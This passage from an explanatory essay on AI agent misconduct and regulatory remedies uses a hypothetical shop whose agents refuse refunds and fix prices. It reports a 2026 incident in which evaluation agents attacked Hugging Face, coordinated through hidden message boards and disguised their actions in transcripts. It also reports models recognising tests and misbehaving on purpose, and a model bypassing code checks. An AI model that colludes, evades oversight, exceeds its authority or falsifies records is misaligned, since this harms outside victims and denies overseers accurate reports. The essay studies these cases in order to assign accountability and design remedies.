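Larkfield's owner has an obvious reason to blame the model. The model's developer has a reason to blame the owner's instructions, especially if its contract already makes business customers responsible for the AI's mistakes. A guilty owner may also want to blame the market alone, because new rules for all sellers would spread the cost of the remedy and no one would be fined.

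Rivals benefit in other ways. The three shops that joined the price agreement would like a regulator to treat Larkfield as the ringleader. A competing developer could win thousands of customers if the model were withdrawn, so the regulator needs to check its evidence about the model's dispositions, even though that evidence may be true.

Regulators also need to consider how their penalties affect the evidence they receive. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) warns that automatic punishment may lead companies to hide faults that others need to know about. One answer is to punish concealment more heavily than the fault itself, so that the owner or developer gains by handing over logs early.

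### The dispute over OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI was in the position of both owner and developer, because it had trained the models, set up the test and run the agents. Critics and defenders still disagreed about whether the instructions, the models or the test conditions were at fault.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. The social scientist Hannes Cools blames human decisions. He argues in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that people chose to switch off safeguards and that the AI followed its prompt. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that the prompt did tell the model to attempt advanced attacks.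 But that instruction was to attack a practice target.

That finding supports blaming the models, as OpenAI eventually did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, then concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Common Dreams reports that the researcher Heidy Khlaaf also rejected the idea of a "rogue" AI and blamed faulty reward functions, the rules that score a model's behaviour in training. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, professor Justin Cappos blames both training and competition, which gives companies little reason to adopt safety controls on their own. His explanation would justify rules for the whole industry as well as retraining.

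Some of these explanations can be true at once. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that an AI can do what it was told and still be misaligned, because misalignment often means pursuing an assigned goal by harmful means. Larkfield's agents would fit that description if they were ordered to raise profits and refused valid claims to do it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents in the test were meant to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages, and they began to adopt one another's goals. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active during the attack joined in. Many of the agents had tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

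#### Evidence about the cause

OpenAI later ran something close to a counterfactual test. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. The conditions therefore mattered a great deal, but the models were still part of the cause, because the conditions could only restrain a tendency that was already there. OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

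A comparison at Anthropic suggests that the model matters too. The blogger thezvi reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that a miscommunication left Anthropic's test environment open to the internet 141,006 times, and that models hacked real companies in three cases. In one case the model realised that its target was real and stopped, while in the other two the model continued. The faulty environment was the same in all three, but three cases are too few to measure how much the choice of model changed the outcome.

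#### Two repairs that did not hold

OpenAI had already tried to fix a similar problem by retraining. After an internal model repeatedly tried to break out of its test environments, the company took it offline and trained it to retain instructions better. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thezvi credits OpenAI with acting but argues that it did not address the underlying cause.

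The other repair treated the agents' conduct as a security fault. On July 5, after an outage in a service that the agents shared, OpenAI's security team began closing the weakness it had found, and later rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' message board. In late May, a different team had seen agents using a message board, but the people leading the response did not know how significant it was. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had made a new board. Rebuilding the service had not changed the models or given them a way out of impossible tasks.

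In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that asking why the models misbehaved is the wrong place to start. They count 64 days between the first warning on May 26 and July 29, when OpenAI found the last version still running, and list alerts after which staff let the tests continue or restarted them. They argue that investigators who concentrate on the models help the company defend itself, because the harm then looks new and unforeseeable. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that talk of a rogue AI shifts the blame from the company to the model.

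This is a strong argument for holding OpenAI liable, because people could have stopped the agents regardless of what was driving them. It is less useful for deciding what to fix. If OpenAI had answered its alerts faster but changed nothing else, its models would still have been willing to attack outsiders. Buying a rival's model might not have helped either, since ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports similar admissions by Anthropic and Meta.

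Commercial interests also affected the lessons the victim took from the attack. Common Dreams reports that Hugging Face's chief executive drew a conclusion that favoured open models, which the company hosts. The conclusion had some basis. According to Straight Arrow, safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, so it had to use a Chinese model instead.

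OpenAI's response addresses several possible causes. It is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It has also isolated its tests more strictly and extended its monitoring. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A combined response makes sense when there are several causes, but if the incidents stop, OpenAI will not know which changes worked unless it tests them separately.

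Outsiders have had limited means of checking whether remedies fit the causes of misconduct. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts, but their remit excluded OpenAI's planned remedies, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated falsely recorded some actions, because agents had been experimenting with ways to disguise what they did. METR, which employs two of the three investigators, wants outside researchers to be able to run the models themselves and reproduce the misconduct. It also wants them to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

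### Checking a remedy afterwards

The same kind of check would help at Larkfield. An investigator can run the shop again with the remedy in place, but a short series of clean runs proves little. If misconduct occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

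*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After 12 clean runs, the upper limit *p* is about 22%, so Larkfield could still cheat in more than one of every five quarters. It takes 299 clean runs to bring that limit down to 1%, or 473 runs if one shows misconduct.

These figures rest on the assumption that the agents behave in the test as they would in the shop. If the model detects that half the runs are tests and always behaves well in those, only the other half provide evidence of how it behaves when it treats the shop as real.

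| Clean runs | Highest rate still allowed | Limit if the model recognised half the runs as tests |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The investigator will rarely know how many tests the model recognised, so the true limit could be higher still. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular kind of misconduct and deliberately committed it.

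Twelve clean runs are stronger evidence of improvement if misconduct was common before. If Larkfield's agents had cheated in 60% of runs, 12 clean runs in a row would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 attempts, so something has almost certainly improved. If they had cheated in 4%, the same streak would occur 61% of the time without any repair. Even a large test can miss very rare misconduct. A test of 300 runs would have had about a 0.6% chance of revealing a case at the rate found in Anthropic's tests, which was three in 141,006.

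The runs also have to be independent. If the agent handles three hundred refund claims in one simulated quarter, it uses the same notes for all of them, and they may all go well because it happened to save a good rule on the first day. The investigator needs separate quarters, with different customers, products and starting records.

A repair can also wear off over time. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested a method in which agents write themselves lessons after a mistake. Of the mistakes they had corrected once, 76.9% stayed corrected when the same task came up again and 67.3% the time after that. For agents that tried again without writing a lesson, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%. A single follow-up soon after the repair would have made both methods look better than they were.

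In the real market, an investigator should compare Larkfield with shops that did not receive the remedy. Suppose the owner pays a fine and the share of valid claims refused falls from 60% to 30%. If the share also falls from 58% to 32% in similar shops that use the same model but paid no fine, the fine accounts for only about four of the 30 percentage points, and something else, perhaps a model update, accounts for the rest. The comparison would be less reliable if the other owners had heard about the fine and changed their own instructions.

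A correct diagnosis should also predict how much the misconduct will change. The warning-shot essay tested the suspicion that a model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was bypassing a check on its code because fixing the errors seemed like too much work. If so, it should have bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If Larkfield's agents refuse valid claims to keep refunds within a limit of 1% of sales, raising the limit to 2% and then 3% should reduce the refusals at each step.

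Finally, the investigator can test the suspected cause by restoring it in a simulation. If the refusals stopped after the owner responded to a fine by rewriting the instructions, restoring the old instructions should bring the refusals back. If it doesn't, something other than the new wording probably stopped them, and the investigator should look for anything else that changed at the same time, such as the model version, the agent's notes or the behaviour of rival shops.

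## Choosing a remedy when the cause stays uncertain

Sometimes these checks can't establish the cause. The developer may have retired the model version that ran Larkfield, the logs may have gaps, or two explanations may fit the results equally well. Larkfield's customers go on losing about $30,000 a quarter while a regulator waits, but the regulator can still do a good deal without knowing the cause.

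### Four steps before the diagnosis

The first step is to stop the conduct while leaving the agents as they are. The platform can block all messages to rival shops and any refusal that a person hasn't approved, and the owner can set the kettle's price by hand. If nobody is free to review claims, Larkfield can pay all of them for a month. If 30 invalid claims of $50 arrived that month, Larkfield would pay $1,500 it didn't owe, but 80 buyers would receive the $4,000 the agents would otherwise have refused them.

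Rewriting the instructions or wiping the agents' memory might also stop the refusals, but investigators could then no longer tell what had caused them. The EU's AI Act addresses this problem for high-risk systems, which probably don't include a kettle shop's refund agent. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The authorities must take measures within seven days of receiving a report, which will often be too soon for a diagnosis.

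Next, the regulator should order the owner, the platform and the developer to preserve the evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what investigators need to reconstruct an incident, including the agent's instructions, everything it read, its reasoning and actions, the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and a log of recent system changes. They would also record the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. At Larkfield, that would show whether the refund system was working when the agent refused a claim.

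These records can disappear quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers could arrange for it to store nothing. An investigator who arrived at the end of a 90-day quarter might find the first 60 days of records gone, including the first improper refusal, where a replay needs to begin. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that even a six-month minimum retention period may end before anyone notices a fault that built up gradually. It adds that the rules setting this minimum don't specify how to record tool calls, memory changes or tasks passed between agents.

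Missing records also make it hard to judge a repair. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the assistant had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge how much risk remained.

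The third step is to put money where the owner can't spend it, usually in escrow, where a neutral party holds it until the dispute ends. Larkfield's known losses are $30,000, but holding $60,000 would be safer if the misconduct may have begun a quarter earlier. Freezing every account would go too far, because a shop that can't pay its suppliers will close and earn nothing towards the refunds.

Larkfield can then repay its buyers. It can start with the refunds, because its order records identify all 240 buyers who are owed one. If it waited for complaints and only one in five of these buyers complained, it would pay $2,400 of the $12,000 it owes. The overcharge is easier to dispute, because the owner might argue that the kettle would have cost $43 without the agreement, not $40. Larkfield could still repay the undisputed $3 per kettle at once, a total of $9,000, and leave the other $9,000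 in escrow. It will agree to this more readily if the payment doesn't count as an admission of guilt.

### Comparing the possible losses

These steps give the regulator time to choose a longer-term remedy, but it may still not know the cause. Suppose the old model is no longer available for testing, and the regulator puts the probability of owner instruction at 50%, agent misalignment at 30% and multi-agent dynamics at 20%. It can choose one of three remedies that each target a single cause, or a package of moderate measures against all three.

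The table gives invented losses for the following year. Each figure is the harm customers would still suffer plus the cost of the remedy, including its cost to people who did nothing wrong. With no remedy, customers would lose about $120,000.

| Remedy | If the owner is the cause | If the model is the cause | If interaction is the cause | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
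| Sanction the owner | $10,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 | $47,000 | $75,000 |
| Retrain the model | $80,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| Restructure | $70,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | $56,000 | $60,000 |
| Moderate package | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 | $25,000 |

The expected loss is the average loss across the causes, weighted by their probabilities. For the owner sanction, it is 50% of $10,000, plus 30% of $80,000, plus 20% of $90,000, or $47,000. Owner instruction is the most likely cause, but the sanction's losses under the other two are so large that the package has a lower expected loss.

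Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen remedy and the smallest loss possible given the actual cause. If the regulator sanctions the owner but the cause turns out to be interaction, the loss is $90,000. Restructuring would have kept it to $15,000, so the regret is $75,000. The package is not the best remedy for any single cause, but its regret never exceeds $25,000. Choosing the remedy with the smallest maximum regret is called minimax regret, and it doesn't require probabilities.

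That makes minimax regret useful when people can't agree on the probabilities, but it also means the rule ignores good evidence. Even if the regulator were 95% sure that the owner ordered the refusals, minimax regret would still favour the package, although the sanction would have a much lower expected loss. If the other two causes are equally likely, the sanction's expected loss falls below $35,000 once the probability of owner instruction exceeds two-thirds. The corresponding thresholds are about 73% for retraining and 60% for restructuring.

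The package's advantage also depends on the size of its loss. In the next table, that loss rises by the same amount under every cause. The last column again treats the other two causes as equally likely.

| Loss under the package | Lowest expected loss | Smallest maximum regret | Owner sanction is best if its cause is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | Package | Package | 67% |
| $45,000 | Package | Package | 53% |
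| $55,000 | Owner sanction | Package | 44% |
| $75,000 | Owner sanction | Restructuring | 44% |

At $55,000, the two rules lead to different choices. A regulator that handles hundreds of similar cases and has reasonable probabilities should choose the remedy with the lowest expected loss, because its mistakes will average out. A regulator with a single case and probabilities that are little more than guesses has a better reason to pay extra to avoid a $75,000 mistake.

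Mixed causes could raise or lower the figures. The package would be less useful if the misconduct required both the owner's instruction and the model's disposition, and more useful if either alone was enough.

#### What a diagnosis is worth

If the regulator could learn the cause for certain before choosing, it would pick the best remedy for each cause and expect a loss of $14,000, which is $21,000 less than the $35,000 expected with the package. Larkfield's regulator therefore shouldn't spend more than $21,000 on an investigation, unless the findings would also help other shops.

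Real tests are sometimes wrong, which makes them much less valuable. Suppose a test identifies the right cause 80% of the time and each wrong cause 10% of the time. Following its results would reduce the expected loss to $26,100, so the test is worth $8,900, less than half the value of a perfect test. A test that identifies the right cause 60% of the time and each wrong cause 20% of the time is worth only $2,600. The regulator should act on that test only when it identifies the owner as the cause, and otherwise use the package.

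The regulator can also begin with the package and keep investigating. If the annual losses build up evenly, three months of the package cost $8,750. The expected total for the year would then be $19,250 with a perfect diagnosis after those three months, or about $28,300 with the 80% test, excluding the cost of the investigation. In practice some costs, such as retraining, come all at once, so switching would save less.

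#### Different remedies for similar shops

A regulator with many similar cases can also divide them between remedies. In *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, Manski (2009) argues that a planner who doesn't know the best policy may want to diversify by treating apparently identical people differently. Suppose 950 shops refuse refunds for the same unknown reason, and the regulator has ruled out their owners as the cause. Restructuring all the shops risks a regret of $40,000 per shop, and retraining the model for all of them risks $55,000. If 550 shops restructure and 400 receive a retrained model, the average regret is about $23,000 per shop whichever cause is correct.

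The moderate package would do slightly better, with a largest regret of $20,000, but the regulator would learn less from it because every shop would receive the same treatment. With a split, one group should improve more than the other, and the regulator can then move everyone to the better remedy. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2025) calls this kind of learning adaptive diversification and discusses the possible objection that society prefers equal treatment. That objection is serious for fines, since punishing one owner and sparing another for the same conduct would be unfair, but it is weaker for preventive measures that every shop may eventually adopt. For price-fixing, the regulator should assign remedies to whole markets rather than to individual shops, because a retrained agent could also change its rivals' prices.

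### What the package contains

The $35,000 figure for the package is invented. A real package would produce nearly equal results across the possible causes only if each part did some good under every one of them.

| Part | If the owner is the cause | If the model is the cause | If interaction is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays first | The owner loses the gain | The owner has a reason to change models and can claim against the developer | Each shop has a reason to leave the agreement and may be able to claim against the others |
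| Bond or insurance | Buyers get paid even if the owner has emptied the company | Buyers get paid while owner and developer argue | Buyers get paid even if a rival shop has closed |
| Limits and human approval | An outside approver can overrule the owner's order | The model can't act alone on risky decisions | A person can end an approval loop or stop a message to a rival |
| Lasting records | Investigators can see what the owner ordered and read | Investigators can replay the case with another model | Investigators can trace who proposed what |
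| A date for retesting | The test may show that the owner has reworded the order | The test may show that a new version has the old fault | The test may show that the agents have found another way to coordinate |

#### Paying first and recovering later

Buyers shouldn't have to work out whether Larkfield's owner or the model's developer was responsible. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that if Company A supplies the training data, B trains the model, C adapts it, D deploys it and a user then causes harm, it is difficult to prove how much each contributed. If Larkfield has to compensate buyers at once, the companies that hold the evidence can dispute responsibility among themselves afterwards. The Indian Express reports that one expert compared this approach to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product, after which the shop pursues the manufacturer.

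Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people divide fault when one apparent culprit can't pay. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented accidents involving AI, such as a deletion of business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked participants to divide the fault again.

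In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user instead of giving all of it to the deployer. Part of this was rescaling, as when someone increases everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for that, blame still shifted towards the victim or user in 26 of the 95 judgments where the calculation was possible. For example, two participants had both assigned 10% of the blame to the victim and 15% to the AI. One then gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, while the other raised the victim's share to 25%. If the loss were $100,000 and the court reduced compensation by the victim's share, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first judgment and $75,000 under the second.

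Joint and several liability would protect victims from the part of this shift that falls on a user with no money, but not from the part that falls on them. Nguyen and colleagues propose it for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They also tested whether jurors would invent fault to help victims once they knew how such rules worked. After participants learned of a rule that made a legal threshold matter, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed that threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. The cases were accidents, so people may react differently to a shop that kept its customers' money.

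Larkfield will still need evidence of the cause for its later claim against the developer. In the earlier example, changing the instruction and changing the model reduced refusals equally, so an equal split of the $12,000 in refunds would be a reasonable convention. If the developer's contract rules out such a claim, a court or legislature would have to override the contract.

The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses like these, but its rules on evidence could serve as a template. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, a court must presume a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. It must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut either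 presumption. In the Larkfield case, a similar rule would stop a developer from defeating the claim by withholding the old model.

Victims of price-fixing already have a version of this remedy in Europe. Under *Chapter III Effect of National Decisions, Limitation Periods, Joint and Several Liability* of the EU's directive on antitrust damages, every company in a cartel owes the victims full compensation and can then recover a share from each of the others based on their responsibility. If each of the four shops overcharged buyers by $6 on 3,000 kettles, the buyers could claim the whole $72,000 from Larkfield. If all four were equally responsible, Larkfield could then recover $54,000 from the other three.

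#### Bonds, insurance and shared funds

A right to full payment does little for buyers if the company has no assets they can collect. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which proposes certifying AI agents that act for people on online platforms, suggests insurance, compliance bonds and escrow. It would let certifiers require insurance or a bond from high-risk providers. If misconduct causes losses at Larkfield's rate and takes six months to discover, a $60,000 bond would cover the buyers' losses. Deterring a dishonest owner might require a bond several times larger, so compensation is the more realistic aim for a small shop.

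A bond can pay out whatever caused the misconduct, but insurance may not. The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy from the insurer Cowbell for small and medium-sized American businesses, due on January 1, 2027. The policy is designed to cover losses when AI systems exceed their authority or act without required approval. If Larkfield's owner had told the agents to refuse refunds, the agents would have stayed within their authority, and the insurer could refuse to pay. The buyers would then have to wait for someone to establish the cause, which the insurance was supposed to make unnecessary. A better policy would pay the buyers first and let the insurer recover the money from an owner who had ordered the misconduct.

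Ordinary business insurance is also becoming less dependable. The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that an American standard-setting body published clauses in January 2026 that exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use of AI. An owner who assumes that an old policy covers the agents may not learn otherwise until they file a claim.

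A shared fund can pay when no single company is clearly responsible. As *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* explains, the American fund for vaccine injuries gets its money from a tax on every dose, and about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Larkfield's marketplace could collect a small fee on each sale for a similar fund. A fund that pays without assigning blame gives nobody much reason to behave better, so it should supplement liability rather than replace it.

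#### Limits and approvals

Limiting the agents' authority reduces the harm that insurance and funds would have to pay for. Suppose the agents may refuse up to $500 of claims a week, and a person must approve any refusal beyond that. The agents could then refuse no more than $6,500 without review in a 13-week quarter, whatever the cause of their misconduct. A weekly total is safer than a limit on each refusal, which an agent could avoid by splitting claims. The platform should enforce the limit, since an agent that ignored the owner's instructions about refunds might also ignore a limit written into those instructions.

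Because the owner may be the cause, someone from the marketplace or an outside firm should make these decisions after reviewing the buyer's evidence. Larkfield can apply the same principle to prices by having a person approve any message to a rival. Agents could still raise prices just by watching one another, so the package also needs enforced rules for the whole marketplace.

#### Measures that can end

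When the cause is uncertain, the regulator has a reason to prefer remedies it can undo. It can lift a suspension, return a bond and raise a spending limit, but it can't bring back a deleted model or a shop that has gone out of business. Temporary measures should end on a fixed date unless new tests support keeping them, because otherwise nobody may have a strong reason to revisit them.

The regulator should also decide in advance what would change the remedy. At Larkfield, it could replace the package with a sanction on the owner if the probability that the owner instructed the misconduct passed 67%, and use the corresponding thresholds for the other remedies. Writing these thresholds down early makes it harder for the owner or the developer to argue later that the evidence should have counted for less. The company should keep records for the whole period, with a copy that neither the owner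 nor the agents can edit, because better records make the later decision more reliable.

### Objections to the package

Making one company pay for what several did can lead to overdeterrence, in which people give up useful activities for fear of the penalty. Under American antitrust law, victims of price-fixing can claim three times their losses. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981, available from Justia) that a company that pays such damages has no right under federal law to recover contributions from the other members of the cartel. Larkfield could therefore owe $216,000 for the four shops' overcharges, 12 times the amount its own buyers lost. An owner who had forbidden collusion might reasonably decide that no pricing agent was worth that risk.

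The Court set out the opposing arguments without choosing between them. Contribution seems fairer, and a defendant who can share the payment has a reason to provide evidence against the others. However, the chance of having to pay for everyone may discourage companies from joining a cartel, and disputes over each member's share prolong cases that are already long. The extra deterrence may be useful against deliberate cartels. When nobody knows whether any owner wanted the agreement, that deterrence is harder to justify, and the European approach of full compensation followed by contribution fits better. The European rules also limit what some small companies with less than 5% of the market owe if full liability would destroy them, except when the company led the cartel.

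Overdeterrence is less of a worry for refunds, because Larkfield would only be returning money it should never have kept. Nguyen and colleagues accept that joint and several liability could burden small AI companies and slow innovation, but think the stronger incentive for safety is worth that risk. Their experiment didn't measure either effect.

Sharing the cost creates the opposite danger, that nobody pays enough to change. Suppose the owner, the developer and the platform each expect to pay a third of the $30,000 loss, and any one of them could prevent the whole loss for $12,000. Prevention would be worthwhile overall, but each would save only $10,000 by paying for it, so none would. Making the company pay first solves this only if the company can't count on recovering two-thirds of the money later. *Delegation Rights* helps here by placing responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent,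 monitor or control the risk. If a $12,000 reviewer would have stopped the refusals, Larkfield should bear the loss for failing to hire one. It should recover from the developer only the part that no reasonable precaution of its own would have prevented.

Insurers may not be able to price the risk. Speakers at the congressional event that Keith covered said that the technology changes quickly and that different companies' systems may share vulnerabilities. Suppose an insurer covers all 4,000 shops that use Larkfield's model and expects one in 50 to have $12,000 of wrongful refusals in a quarter. If the shops fail independently, the insurer should expect claims of about $960,000. If the fault is in the model, all 4,000 shops may fail together, producing claims of $48 million. That is close to the $50 million maximum the reinsurer Munich Re offers on a policy for AI errors, according to the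 Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

An insurer can protect itself by covering fewer shops that use the same model and by capping its total payouts. Small shops are also much easier to insure than the largest developers. One insurance executive told the newspaper that enough cover for those developers "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers often simulate how likely errors are before setting the terms of an AI policy, so a shop that buys insurance can also get an outside test of its model, even if the price is only a rough guess. If no insurer will offer a policy, a bond would still work, but it would tie up money that a small shop could spend on stock.

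Human approval may also remove the reason for using agents. *Liability for Robots* argues that as machines become more skilled, their operators are often unwise to overrule them. A tired reviewer may make more mistakes than the agent, and a buyer will wait longer for an answer. But this argument depends on the machine being good at what its customers need, and Larkfield's record has put that in doubt.

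The burden of human review also depends on how many decisions need approval. Suppose Larkfield's agents would refuse 240 valid and 100 invalid claims in a quarter. Under the weekly limit, they could decide about 130 of these alone and would pass about 210 to a person, who would need 35 hours to review them at ten minutes each. If the pricing agent made 500 price changes a day, there would be fewer than one reviewed refusal for every 200 price changes. The agents could still order stock, answer questions and pay valid claims without waiting for anyone. If the retest showed that they were now refusing the right claims, the regulator could raise the weekly limit.
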